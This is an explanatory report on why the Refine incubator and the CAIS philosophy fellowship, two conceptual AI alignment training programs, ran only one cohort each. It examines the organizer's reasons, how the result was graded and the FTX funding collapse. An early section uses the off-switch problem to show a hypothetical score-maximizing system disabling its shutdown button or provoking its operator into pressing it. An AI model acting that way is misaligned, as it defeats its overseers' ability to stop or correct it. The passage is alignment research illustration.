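# Why conceptual alignment incubators closed after one or two cohorts

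## What a conceptual alignment incubator is and which programs stopped early

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers test hypotheses by experimenting on existing machine-learning models, while conceptual alignment researchers work mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. Agent foundations, the most mathematical branch of conceptual research, studies what an agent, a goal or a belief is. From 2022, a handful of organizations set up short programs to train people for conceptual work. At least one, an incubator called Refine that the London company Conjecture hosted in 2022, took a single cohort (a group of participants who go through a program together) and then stopped.

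### What conceptual researchers do, and why it is hard to teach

The off-switch problem is a typical example. Suppose a system chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Finishing its task scores 10, but there is a 30% chance that an operator will press the shutdown button first, which scores 0. Leaving the button alone therefore has an expected score of 7 (0.7 × 10). Disabling the button takes some effort, which lowers the score by, say, 1 point, but it guarantees that the system finishes the task, so the expected score is 9. The system disables the button, even though nobody programmed it to be hostile.

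The obvious fix is to award points for a shutdown too. If the award is 12, leaving the button alone is worth 10.6, but provoking the operator into pressing it is worth 11 (again after a deduction of 1), so the system provokes the operator. If the award is exactly 10, the system gains nothing by disabling the button or provoking anyone. But if a wire in the button comes loose, the system won't mend it, because mending it loses a tenth of a point and gains nothing. An award of 11 happens to work with these numbers, since leaving the button alone is worth 10.3 and provoking the operator is worth 10. It stops working as soon as the deduction for provoking the operator falls below 0.7, and the designers would have to know that deduction in advance for every situation the system might meet.

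Researchers can study whether a cleverer scoring rule escapes the trap by writing proofs, without training a model. Elliott Thornley worked on the problem in *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, an October 2023 draft he wrote as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Other conceptual work uses no mathematics. *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (D'Alessandro, 2023), a draft from the same fellowship, asks whether a system that follows moral duties would be safe.

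Anyone can check the arithmetic above, but a newcomer needs someone else to judge whether the set-up matches real systems (does a trained model have anything like a single score?), which is much harder. In *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, CAIS called the field's problems "imprecise, nebulous, hard-to-define" and posted its fellows' drafts to get comments. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, complained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, gives little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to beginners. He wrote that the real source of feedback is asking other researchers, whom a beginner usually doesn't know. He was advertising a program meant to fill that gap, so he had a reason to exaggerate it.

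The work is also slow. Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, ran a three-month fellowship for four people that produced no papers, and its founder explains why in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. An empirical team can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment and write it up within three months, and even a surprising result often makes a paper. He thinks useful progress that can be communicated takes longer in agent foundations. His fellows spent most of their time getting up to speed, as had an earlier group he led. He partly blames his own skill, and two small groups under one leader are weak evidence. But most of these programs also last about three months, so if he is right, they end at roughly the point where the research could begin.

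### Courses, apprenticeships and incubators

An incubator is a fixed-length program that helps participants develop their own research directions. By the last week, they are working on their own questions rather than a textbook's or a mentor's. A course teaches a fixed syllabus, and an apprenticeship program assigns each participant to an established researcher and to that researcher's agenda.

Shimi made this distinction when he opened Refine. He argued that existing programs had people work under researchers on established directions, and that none existed specifically to produce independent conceptual researchers. Refine paid its fellows to work in Conjecture's offices for three months. They did not have to follow Conjecture's research agenda, and Shimi did not want them working on his own ideas either. By the end, each fellow was supposed to have a research bet good enough to be funded.

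Most real programs fall between these types. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, gives every fellow a mentor, as an apprenticeship does, but the project comes from the fellow's own field. Dovetail is closer to an apprenticeship, because its founder wants the group to work on one agenda and turned away applicants whose interests were too far from his, although he let the fellows choose projects they liked. MATS, a large program known in 2022 as SERI MATS, is simply an apprenticeship. The CAIS philosophers wrote their own papers on topics CAIS cared about, so their fellowship most resembles an incubator, though of these programs only Refine was called one.

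### What counts as early closure

Here, a program counts as closed early if it ran only one or two cohorts, even if no one announced its end. Organizers can take other jobs and leave the application page up without posting that the program is over.

The definition is too broad because it includes programs planned as one-offs, which never have a second cohort. These programs ended on schedule, so there is no early closure to explain. The count must therefore exclude programs whose organizers said beforehand that they would run only once.

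The CAIS philosophy fellowship counts as an early closure, although no one at CAIS seems to have called it one. CAIS had considered a second cohort. When a doctoral student asked about one in the comments on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, an organizer replied that it would depend on several things, including the results of the first round, and that if all went well they would be "excited to run this again next year". By CAIS's count, the fellows in the first round produced eighteen original papers. In July 2026, CAIS's page for the fellowship still listed only the 2023 edition.

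Young programs are hard to classify for a different reason, since every program has had only one cohort at some point. *AFFINE a retrospective*, written a month after an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment, calls the retreat AFFINE's first seminar, which suggests that the organizers hoped to run more. Having had only one cohort is not a sign that AFFINE closed. A program counts as closed only once the date for its next cohort has clearly passed.

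### The programs

The table sets the two that stopped beside three that did not.

| Program | First year | Cohorts to date | Host | Funder | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 2022 | 1 | Conjecture | No outside funder named in the organizer's retrospective | Ended |
| CAIS philosophy fellowship | 2023 | 1 | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | No edition since 2023, no announced end |
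| PIBBSS | 2022 | 5, if it ran every summer | Principles of Intelligence | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, others | Active, winter cohort due in November |
| Dovetail | 2024 | 2, with a third advertised | Dovetail | Long-Term Future Fund, then ARIA | Active |
| MATS | 2022 or earlier | More than 2 | MATS Research | None named in the 2026 call for applicants | Active, autumn cohort in session |

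Some entries in the table are better supported than others. The Refine row is based on Shimi's retrospective, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (24 November 2022), in which he writes that he plans no new cohort "in the foreseeable future". The Alignment Forum's *Refine* entry, last updated in November 2025, describes the incubator in the past tense. For the philosophy fellowship, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists a grant recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field. The Center for AI Safety still runs fellowships; its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) is for scholars in economics, law, international relations and neighboring disciplines.

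The PIBBSS fellowship has been active since 2022, and its latest round took place in London in summer 2026, according to *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*. The figure of five cohorts is inferred from those dates. The fellowship's host later took the name Principles of Intelligence, according to *PrincInt PIBBSS Opportunities*. The funders are the least reliable entry in the table because they come from an unofficial copy of the Principles of Intelligence home page.

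Dovetail paid for its first fellowship with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to small projects and individual researchers in AI safety. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then paid for the round advertised in *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*. The listing *Research Fellowship (2026)* invited applications for another round by 17 May 2026. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a ten-week cohort from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

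Other programs may have ended without leaving much trace. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announces the AISafety.com map of organizations and projects in the field, mentions a "graveyard" for discontinued projects but names none of them. As of March 2026, the map includes PIBBSS, Dovetail and MATS but not Refine or the philosophy fellowship. This agrees with the table but is weak evidence, because a map can also omit programs by mistake.

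Two programs fit the definition, but only Refine is a clear case. It described itself as an incubator, and its organizer published an account of why it ended. Neither is true of the philosophy fellowship, an academic program whose early end is inferred from a promise that had no public follow-up.

### Four tests for an explanation

Several things could explain these endings. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. Host organizations changed direction, organizers wore out, and mentors were scarce. Funders may have preferred legible output (results that outsiders can check quickly, such as papers or code), and larger programs may have absorbed the work. Two cases are too few to settle the matter statistically, but we can apply the same four tests to each explanation.

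1. The cause came before the decision to stop.
2. The organizer names it as a reason.
3. Records of money or staff agree with it.
4. Similar programs that were free of the cause survived.

An invented example shows how a reason can pass one test and fail the other. A program runs one cohort from June to August. On 20 September, its organizer emails the host that there will be no second cohort. In December, she publishes a retrospective blaming the rent, but the landlord's letter raising the rent is dated 15 October. The rent passes the second test and fails the first. Unless she can show that by September she already expected the increase, it cannot be why she stopped, even if she sincerely remembers it that way.

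Suppose that her main funder had announced in August that it was halving its budget, but a bank statement shows that the money for her second cohort had arrived in July. Two similar programs with other funders went on to hold second cohorts. The budget cut passes the first and fourth tests, so from the outside it looks like the explanation. It fails the second test because the organizer never mentioned it, and the third because she already had the money.

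Failing the test on the order of events rules a cause out, or nearly so. An organizer's failure to mention a cause is much weaker evidence against it, because people leave out quarrels with a host and money troubles that embarrass a donor. For the same reason, a cause that an organizer does name may simply be the most presentable one. Shimi's retrospective, for example, appeared under the name of his employer, which was also the host. Records are good evidence where they exist, but small programs seldom publish any. The fourth test can also count against a cause, since if a program had the same trouble and carried on, the trouble was not enough by itself to close one.

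All four tests can be started for Refine. Its cohort finished a few weeks before the retrospective of 24 November 2022, and Shimi must have decided to stop by that date. No one has published a date or a reason for the end of the philosophy fellowship, so the second test cannot be applied and the first can only use a window of many months. The fourth test is weak for both programs because the surviving programs available for comparison, PIBBSS, Dovetail and MATS, all give participants a mentor or an agenda to work under, which Refine set out not to do.

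## The Refine incubator and its organizer's reasons for ending it

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022), Adam Shimi explained why he was starting Refine, whose first cohort began shortly afterward. No existing approach to alignment looked to him like a full solution. He also read the history of science as showing that hard discoveries seldom come from one genius and usually come from many people who each try something different and find part of the evidence. He concluded that alignment needed far more conceptual researchers, working from many more angles.

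### The case against specialist mentors

Shimi thought that existing training worked against variety. Almost every program for new conceptual researchers relied on established ones as mentors, and a newcomer who learns the problem from such a mentor also absorbs the mentor's assumptions about what sort of things the problem consists of. Shimi called these assumptions "ontological commitments". For example, a newcomer whose mentor thinks of every AI system as maximizing a score, like the system in the off-switch problem, will probably spend her three months looking for a better scoring rule and may never ask whether trained systems have scores at all.

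Shimi also complained that both candidates and organizers wrongly assumed that entering conceptual research requires knowing all the earlier literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, and having a background in machine learning. He wrote that the field has more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas matter more than complete coverage, and that a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. In his view, newcomers can pick up the machine learning they need as they go.

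None of the programs he knew of solved the problem he saw. SERI MATS was an apprenticeship, which he called an "accelerated PhD". In AI Safety Camp, teams of newcomers work on research projects. Its early editions had lacked detailed feedback, and the latest one, which he had helped with, had become another accelerated PhD. PIBBSS aimed for diversity, but creating conceptual researchers wasn't its direct purpose. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course, and he thought it strongly reflected the assumptions of Richard Ngo, the researcher behind it.

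Refine would use generalist mentors, who give feedback on any research direction instead of supervising work on one of their own. Shimi hoped that a generalist who understood the problem well could steer participants toward its hard parts without giving them a ready-made way of seeing it. In 2022, Shimi was the only generalist mentor.

### Selection, two weeks of teaching and ten weeks of feedback

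Shimi ranked three qualities in applicants. The most important was being "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep trying new things until they solve a problem. The second was access to strange ideas from outside the field. In the call for applicants, he retold a story about a professional juggler who got his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punch machine, and whose imitators could copy the moves but not the inspiration. An understanding of alignment came last, because he assumed that anyone who bothered to apply already had the minimum.

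Before the incubator started, participants were to read five posts by established researchers (Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares), each with a different view of the problem. They would therefore still be introduced to the field by its leading figures.

The first two weeks were for teaching. Week one covered the history and philosophy of science, including "productive mistakes", which are wrong ideas that other people can build on, and "epistemological vigilance", the habit of checking whether the hidden assumptions behind ordinary science still hold in alignment. Week two covered a map of conceptual alignment research and "Unbounded Atomic Optimization", Shimi's abstract account of what makes alignment hard. In the call for applicants, he had promised a longer introduction, with about a month on the existing approaches and the assumptions behind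 them.

For the remaining ten weeks, participants would repeatedly come up with an idea, discuss it and write it up. Suppose a participant proposes the award for shutdown from the off-switch problem. She and Shimi first list the idea's assumptions, for instance that the designers know the cost of every action. Next they ask what is worth keeping, perhaps the observation that a system leaves the button alone if it gains nothing by disabling it. Then they look for failures, such as the loose wire that the system won't mend. If they see a way forward, the idea stays open and the next round starts from a question the discussion raised, such as whether a system can be indifferent to shutdown and still have an incentive to keep its button working. If they don't, or if the idea is irrelevant or not a priority, they close it, and she writes up what she learned and starts on another idea.

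At the end, participants would produce a final write-up and get help with grant applications or jobs. Five established researchers (Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Hubinger and Wentworth) agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and judge whether they found it exciting.

Shimi worried about how constant judgment would affect people. He quoted a passage by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb about people who work for years without visible results and lose the respect of those around them. He decided to judge only twice, when selecting participants and when writing the post-mortem, and to spend the months in between helping them.

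### The cohort of August to October 2022

The cohort was due to begin in France, for administrative reasons, and then move to Conjecture's offices in London. In July Shimi wrote that the LTFF was funding the first cohort while Conjecture handled the operations. Refine covered travel and housing and paid a stipend. The call for applicants had put the stipend at about $3,000 a month after tax, so five stipends for three months would come to about $45,000.

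The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. According to Shimi, two had already been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

The group had its first "blog post day" after a single week of reading, discussion and exercises, and by the end it had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, or roughly one per person every two and a half weeks. The forum's list of Refine posts includes Chin's *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* and two by Bricman, *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* and *Representational Tethers*. Each of the three received 17 or 18 points from readers' votes, compared with 51 for Shimi's later account of what he had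 learned, though votes measure attention at least as much as quality.

### The score of 0 out of 5

In his November 2022 retrospective, Shimi judged Refine only by whether it had created conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". He named Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes as examples of such researchers.

Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but Shimi didn't think these differed radically from established approaches. One was still working out a bet. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means growing the field, for example by running programs, instead of doing research. The last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original metric. He didn't say which participant was which.

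He was happy with much of the rest. Several alignment researchers had told him that the participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. All five had become more productive and met many people in the field. In the leaving survey, all of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had done more for them than what they would otherwise have done.

At least two participants were deeply involved in alignment before they arrived, so their understanding at the end may owe little to Refine. In a footnote to the forum copy of Conjecture's retrospective, Shimi admits that some participants already worked in the field and that some researchers gave negative feedback. He argues that praise is especially strong evidence in a field as negative as this one. That's a reasonable argument, but he doesn't report how many researchers praised the work, how many criticized it, or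 who they were. The five people who had agreed in July to act as judges don't appear in that role in the retrospective. The survey is even weaker evidence because it had only five respondents, the program had just paid them for three months, and its organizer had promised to help them find money or jobs.

Shimi expected most, if not all, of the five to make relevant contributions to alignment. His account ends in November 2022, so it can't show whether they did.

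### What Shimi thought had gone wrong

He put the failure down to "lack of optimization", and he found it at three points in the program.

One was advertising. Shimi had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers used by effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) and rationalists (an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk). The applicants were therefore similar in many ways, though none of the five he chose was British or American. He thought he had never had any chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist, and that finding one would have taken deliberate outreach. He added that every training program he knew had this problem, and that even PIBBSS struggled to recruit from the social sciences.

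Another was selection. Shimi wrote that if participants are to do independent conceptual work right after the program, the organizer has to select strongly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and material hardship of independent research, generating their own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and change their minds. Most of the cohort did well on these, but everyone needed to improve on at least one.

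Shimi also faulted the program's structure. The sessions were mostly discussions of Unbounded Atomic Optimization and epistemological vigilance, plus feedback on ideas, but he now thought participants first needed a detailed working model of the alignment problem. He would have given them explicit exercises and a broad survey of the state of the art, and had them find as many flaws as possible in existing models of alignment. Participants did eventually get such a model, but if they had started with it, the mentor would have spent much less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

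The tour resembles the introductory month that the organizer had promised in the call for applicants and then cut. The mentoring turned out to depend on an understanding of alignment, the quality he had ranked last in applicants.

But this fix may conflict with Refine's goal, and Shimi doesn't discuss the tension. Refine was set up so that participants wouldn't absorb established researchers' assumptions, which they could easily pick up from a thorough tour of the state of the art. Perhaps a newcomer can learn several approaches critically without adopting any of them, which seems to be the idea behind the hole-poking exercise. But anyone who understands the existing work well enough to produce something relevant may, for that reason, produce a variation on it, which is roughly what the two participants with bets of their own had done.

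Shimi may also have been less of a generalist mentor than planned. He wrote that he mostly taught his own concepts and that his only real contribution was his "own idiosyncratic ideas", which he could share without running a program. If so, Refine replaced several mentors' assumptions with one mentor's, though the retrospective contains no evidence on whether participants adopted them.

### His reasons for planning no second cohort

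Shimi gave three reasons for ending Refine. He said that aiming properly at its target would take more effort and that SERI MATS was doing a great job of scaling conceptual alignment research. He also considered the work of his epistemology team at Conjecture, which studied how to tackle the alignment problem and why it is hard, more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

His diagnosis explains the first reason. Outreach to linguists and sociologists, stricter selection and a new curriculum would all have taken time, and Shimi both ran the program and did the mentoring. But an organizer could have fixed every fault he listed, so the diagnosis could also have served as a plan for a second cohort. He must have had another reason for not wanting to make the effort.

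One of Shimi's reasons for ending Refine was SERI MATS. In July he had written that its participants were "heavily directed and biased" toward existing assumptions, but in November he praised it and said that its organizers seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas. A commenter on the retrospective objected that MATS matched each participant with a mentor and didn't emphasize radically new agendas. Shimi replied that he had given the organizers some of his material on the history of science, and that he understood they were now giving participants a broader view of the field. He also explained that when he conceived Refine, most of the other programs didn't exist or weren't well established, and people outside America had nothing to join in person. That explains why he started Refine but not why his view changed between July and November, since SERI MATS and PIBBSS were both running in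 July, when he judged that neither filled the gap. He conceded that MATS probably wouldn't reach people with very different backgrounds, and hoped that PIBBSS might.

Shimi's longest argument was for returning to his own research, and in it he questioned whether Refine's goal had been right at all. He wrote that the main difficulty is working out what has to happen for alignment to succeed and who is best suited to do it, and that creating new researchers leaves this to the next generation. That may be wise if powerful AI is far off, because each generation can train more researchers. Even if it is close, training others may be the best choice for someone with no ideas about the hard questions. But Shimi believed that powerful AI could be close, and he had a plan. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost any field-builder he knew, so Refine seemed to him a poor use of his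 time.

Each step in Shimi's argument depends on the one before, and the weakest is his confidence in his own plan. Someone who thinks they know how to attack an unsolved problem will find training other people less urgent, and most such plans fail. Shimi had opened his July argument by saying that no current approach looked sufficient and that a hard problem calls for many people trying different things. His new argument holds only if his own approach is promising enough to outweigh whatever several more cohorts might have come up with, and he doesn't estimate the value of either.

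He had also expected the two jobs to help each other. In July he saw a "strong synergy" between Refine and the epistemology team. He thought the team's researchers would make good generalist mentors because they knew how science progresses and had few commitments to any one approach. By November the jobs were competing for his time, probably because the team hadn't produced any other mentors by then, though Shimi doesn't say so.

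### Is 0 out of 5 a fair measure?

One commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered the program more of a success than Shimi did. The comment appeared in May 2024, more than a year after that conversation, on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), a report by MATS staff on hiring in the field. The commenter thought it a bit harsh to count only genuinely new directions, because even a perfectly run program would rarely produce one. Success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach, the commenter argued, and two of Shimi's five participants had that.

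Some arithmetic supports the commenter. If an excellent program turned one participant in ten into a researcher with a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would still produce no such researcher about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a success rate of one in five, the chance of producing none is still 33%. It falls to one in twenty only at a success rate of about 45%, and nobody expected Refine to turn almost half its participants into the next Christiano or Kosoy. The score of 0 out of 5 therefore shows very little except that Refine wasn't spectacularly good at its task.

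The same numbers are also a reason for Shimi to stop. At a success rate of one in ten, an organizer needs 29 participants for a 95% chance of at least one success. That means six cohorts of five, or eighteen months of running the program without a break, and for most of that time the organizer wouldn't know whether it was working. A commenter who defends the cohort by saying that successes are rare is also implying that each success is very expensive. Whether the expense is justified depends on the value of a new agenda, which Shimi had begun to doubt.

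A second commenter in the same discussion preferred a different, perhaps lower, bar. Established researchers would judge whether participants were well on the way to promising new directions, based on whether they were resourceful, could both generate ideas and discard bad ones, and didn't avoid the hard parts of the problem. This is close to the review Shimi had arranged in July. It would be a better measure for a short program because it captures partial progress, while a score of 0 out of 5 counts only the participants who found such a direction. Shimi had comments from researchers that he could have reported this way, but he published only a one-line summary of them.

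The score also depends on which of Refine's stated aims is used. In the call for applicants, the aim was only for each fellow to produce a fundable research bet. In November, two participants were pursuing their own bets and a third was still building one, so by that standard Refine might have scored two or three out of five, if funders agreed that the bets were promising. In July, the aim was to increase both the amount and the variety of conceptual research. Shimi graded the pilot on variety alone, which was the strictest choice. He had been asking for "wildly different approaches" since before the cohort began, so he didn't invent this standard afterwards.

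Both commenters thought that three months was too short. One estimated that getting started on a conceptual direction takes about ten times as long, or roughly two and a half years. The founder of Dovetail, whose fellows spent most of their three months getting up to speed, holds a milder version of this view. Shimi himself had quoted Taleb on people whose results arrive late and all at once, but he graded his participants a few weeks after they finished. Still, the short program wasn't obviously a mistake. The commenter who had talked to Shimi pointed out that the organizer of a much longer program has to meet a high standard, because participants who might have done better elsewhere lose years instead of months.

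### A pilot that failed, on its organizer's word

In July, Shimi called Refine an experiment. If it produced exciting research and researchers, Conjecture would prioritize replicating, improving and scaling it. If it didn't, they would learn from the failure and "iterate on other options" for creating varied conceptual researchers. On this reading, Refine closed because the pilot failed and Shimi followed his stated plan.

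Shimi judged the Refine pilot a failure, published the lessons and didn't scale it. He also gave up the goal of creating conceptual researchers and left that job to SERI MATS and others. In the call for applicants, he had said that he expected other cohorts to follow and encouraged people who missed the first round to apply anyway. Because he later decided against a second cohort, Refine counts as an early closure rather than a planned one-off.

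The score was also probably not the deciding reason for ending Refine. Of Shimi's reasons, only the complaint about effort depended on how the cohort went. If one of the five had come out with a radically different agenda, SERI MATS would have been growing just the same, and Shimi would still have believed that his own research was more important than field-building. A better result might have changed his mind about field-building, or persuaded Conjecture to find someone else to run Refine. But the retrospective suggests that the poor result mainly made it easier for him to act on a preference he already had by November.

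Nearly all of this comes from Shimi, who designed Refine, chose and mentored the participants, graded the result and wrote the account of why it ended. His employer, Conjecture, published that account as part of its own work. The harsh grade makes him more credible, since someone protecting his reputation would have led with the survey and the 25 posts. But a failed experiment is also a convenient explanation for a company to publish, because it avoids the question of whether the company wanted its researcher back. Shimi described his epistemology work as promising "to me and Conjecture", so both wanted him to do it, and an outsider can't tell from his account who wanted it first. Shimi does seem to have stood by what he wrote. The commenter who talked to him afterwards said Shimi didn't think there was much to add.

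The explanation that Refine closed because its pilot failed does fairly well on the tests set out earlier. The cohort ended before Shimi announced his decision, and he calls the result a failure and gives the effort of fixing it as a reason to stop. Independent records are unavailable because the reviewers' verdicts and the survey answers are not public. Shimi does not include money among his reasons, even though he published them in the month that FTX collapsed.

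## Whether the 2022 FTX collapse cut off the money

In early November 2022, customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them because billions of dollars had gone to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Shimi published his retrospective on Refine thirteen days later. He didn't mention FTX in it, but the dates are close enough to make a connection plausible.

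### The Future Fund and its unpaid grants

Bankman-Fried's foundation opened its Future Fund to the public in late February 2022. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* said the team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle spend $1 billion. The areas it wanted to support included the safe development of AI. By 1 September, the staff had committed over $160 million, and outside grantmakers authorized by the fund had promised another $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022).

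The LTFF, which paid for Refine's cohort, was much smaller than the Future Fund. It paid out about $12 million in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, according to *April 2023*, its report on recent grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The Future Fund had promised seventeen times as much in about six months. Only part of that money was for AI safety, and adding up the announced AI grants would overstate the amount because the fund never paid some of them.

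The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Four days later, Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all the fund's grants was unclear.

Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up the company can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed, known as a clawback. A program that received $200,000 in June might have spent it all on stipends by August. If the bankruptcy estate then demanded the money back, the organizer would owe $200,000 she didn't have. If she still had the money and expected such a demand, it would be prudent to leave it in the bank, but her program would then stop.

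Readers raised this worry as soon as *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022) appeared. The worry was realistic, because the FTX estate later investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the philosophy fellowship. Open Philanthropy paid for the fellowship, so a clawback could have affected it only through the center.

### Three routes from FTX to a closed program

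The collapse would have affected a program most directly by ending its own grant. This would be easy to trace, because the program would appear on the Future Fund's list of grantees, a payment would be missing, and the next cohort's budget would have a shortfall.

A program with no connection to FTX can still lose funding if its host, which pays for its office or its organizer's salary, loses an investor or donor and has to cut spending. The host's list of investors and any general cuts after November 2022, such as layoffs or canceled projects, would help show whether this happened. A host that closes one small program while hiring for everything else probably has another reason.

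The third route is crowding. Projects that have lost FTX money apply to the remaining funders, which have no more to give than before. Say a fund can pay for 20 projects and receives 40 applications in the autumn. In the spring, 20 former FTX grantees apply as well, so the acceptance rate falls from a half to a third. A program that ranked 18th in the autumn might now rank 25th and get nothing, though neither it nor the fund ever received money from FTX. The evidence would be a renewal application that the funder refused or put on hold. But an organizer who expects a refusal may never apply, and then the only record is in her emails or her memory.

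### The grant behind Refine

Refine didn't lose an FTX grant. The LTFF paid for its only cohort, which finished before FTX failed.

The size of the LTFF's grant is harder to establish. Bergal and colleagues list most of the fund's grants from the period, but none under the name of Refine or Shimi. The best candidate is a grant of $234,121 to Jessica Cooper in March 2022, to try out a new London organization "aiming to 10x the number of AI safety researchers". Shimi traced Refine partly to a project for an independent lab with Cooper, and the date and city fit. The match is still an inference, and Refine's grant could be missing from the list. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The list also includes an anonymous grant for "AI safety field-building" from February 2022, but at $32,568 it was too small to cover five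 stipends.

If the Cooper grant did pay for Refine, it came to about $47,000 per participant, including a stipend of about $9,000. Housing and travel might have cost another $4,000 a month per participant (a guess), or $60,000 for the cohort. That would leave about $129,000 for salaries, overheads or a second cohort. Without accounts, an outsider can't tell whether any of it was left in November, but Refine may still have had money when Shimi ended it.

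Shimi had experience applying to the LTFF, which had given him $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). No public record shows that he applied for a second Refine grant, but he may still have done so, because the fund publishes the grants it makes but not the applications it rejects.

### Bankman-Fried's stake in Conjecture

Conjecture, which hosted Refine, named FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as one of several investors when it introduced itself in April 2022. The company received roughly $10 million that year, mostly from commercial investors, but Bankman-Fried's share is not public.

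Losing an investor is different from losing a grant because an investor usually pays for shares at once, and the company keeps the cash. If the investor goes bankrupt, his creditors get the shares. If Bankman-Fried had put in $1 million of the $10 million, FTX's bankruptcy on 11 November would not have reduced the cash Conjecture had in the bank. Conjecture would have lost the hope of a second investment from him, and it might have worried about a clawback.

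Conjecture doesn't seem to have been forced to shut things down. It grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, though it hired most of them in 2022, and it released a commercial transcription product in early 2023. It also kept receiving money for training programs. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records an October 2022 grant of $457,380 to host a London extension of MATS. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture almost $470,000 more to host other people's programs. This included $245,000 for MATS in 2023 and $223,569 for ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills to people interested in AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*, an unofficial copy of the grant entry, dates the ARENA grant to after February 2023.

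Shimi's next job is also evidence against a cash shortage. The LTFF had paid for Refine, while his epistemology team did Conjecture's own research and earned nothing. A company short of money would want more of its staff on externally funded work, but Shimi moved off it. This argument is weaker if the LTFF grant didn't cover his salary, which is possible, since Conjecture also supplied the operations staff. Even so, the only evidence that the FTX collapse affected Refine through Conjecture's finances is Bankman-Fried's name on a list of investors.

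### How tight money became for small projects

Competition for grants did increase. Applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Much of this growth came during 2022, when FTX was still making grants, so the collapse made an existing problem worse. *April 2023* records that the fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on humanity's long-term future. By the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

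By July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,870 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. Some applicants apparently didn't know. In the comments on the forum copy of its report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), one reader said they had just talked to an applicant who didn't know about the hold, and another said they had heard nothing since applying at the end of April.

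The two measures compound. Suppose 100 projects as good as those the fund supported in early 2022 had applied in mid-2023. About 28 would have fallen below the new bar and 29 of the remaining 72 would have been put on hold, leaving 43 funded. A small program that had easily won a grant before the collapse could no longer count on another.

The shortage lasted. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from late 2023, put the loss from the Future Fund at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected, and cited an LTFF manager's estimate that the fund was short by $450,000 a month. Most of the Future Fund loss was money people had hoped for, so spending didn't necessarily fall by that much. The LTFF's own spending rose for a while, reaching $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, compared with an average of about $760,000 over the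 sixteen months to April.

The decision dates in the LTFF's list of grants also suggest a pause rather than a stop. The list has 17 grants from October 2022, 19 from November and only three from December, then 13 from January, 17 from February and 29 from March. December is a short working month, and the list leaves out grantees who didn't want publicity, so the dip may overstate the slowdown.

Since then, money has returned to the field, but not to the fund that paid for Refine. The 2024 figures below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the later ones from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which has tracked grantmakers in 2026. The two may count AI safety funding differently, so the table is better for comparing funders than for calculating exact growth rates.

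| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $63.6 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | $35 million | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | $3 million | No figure |

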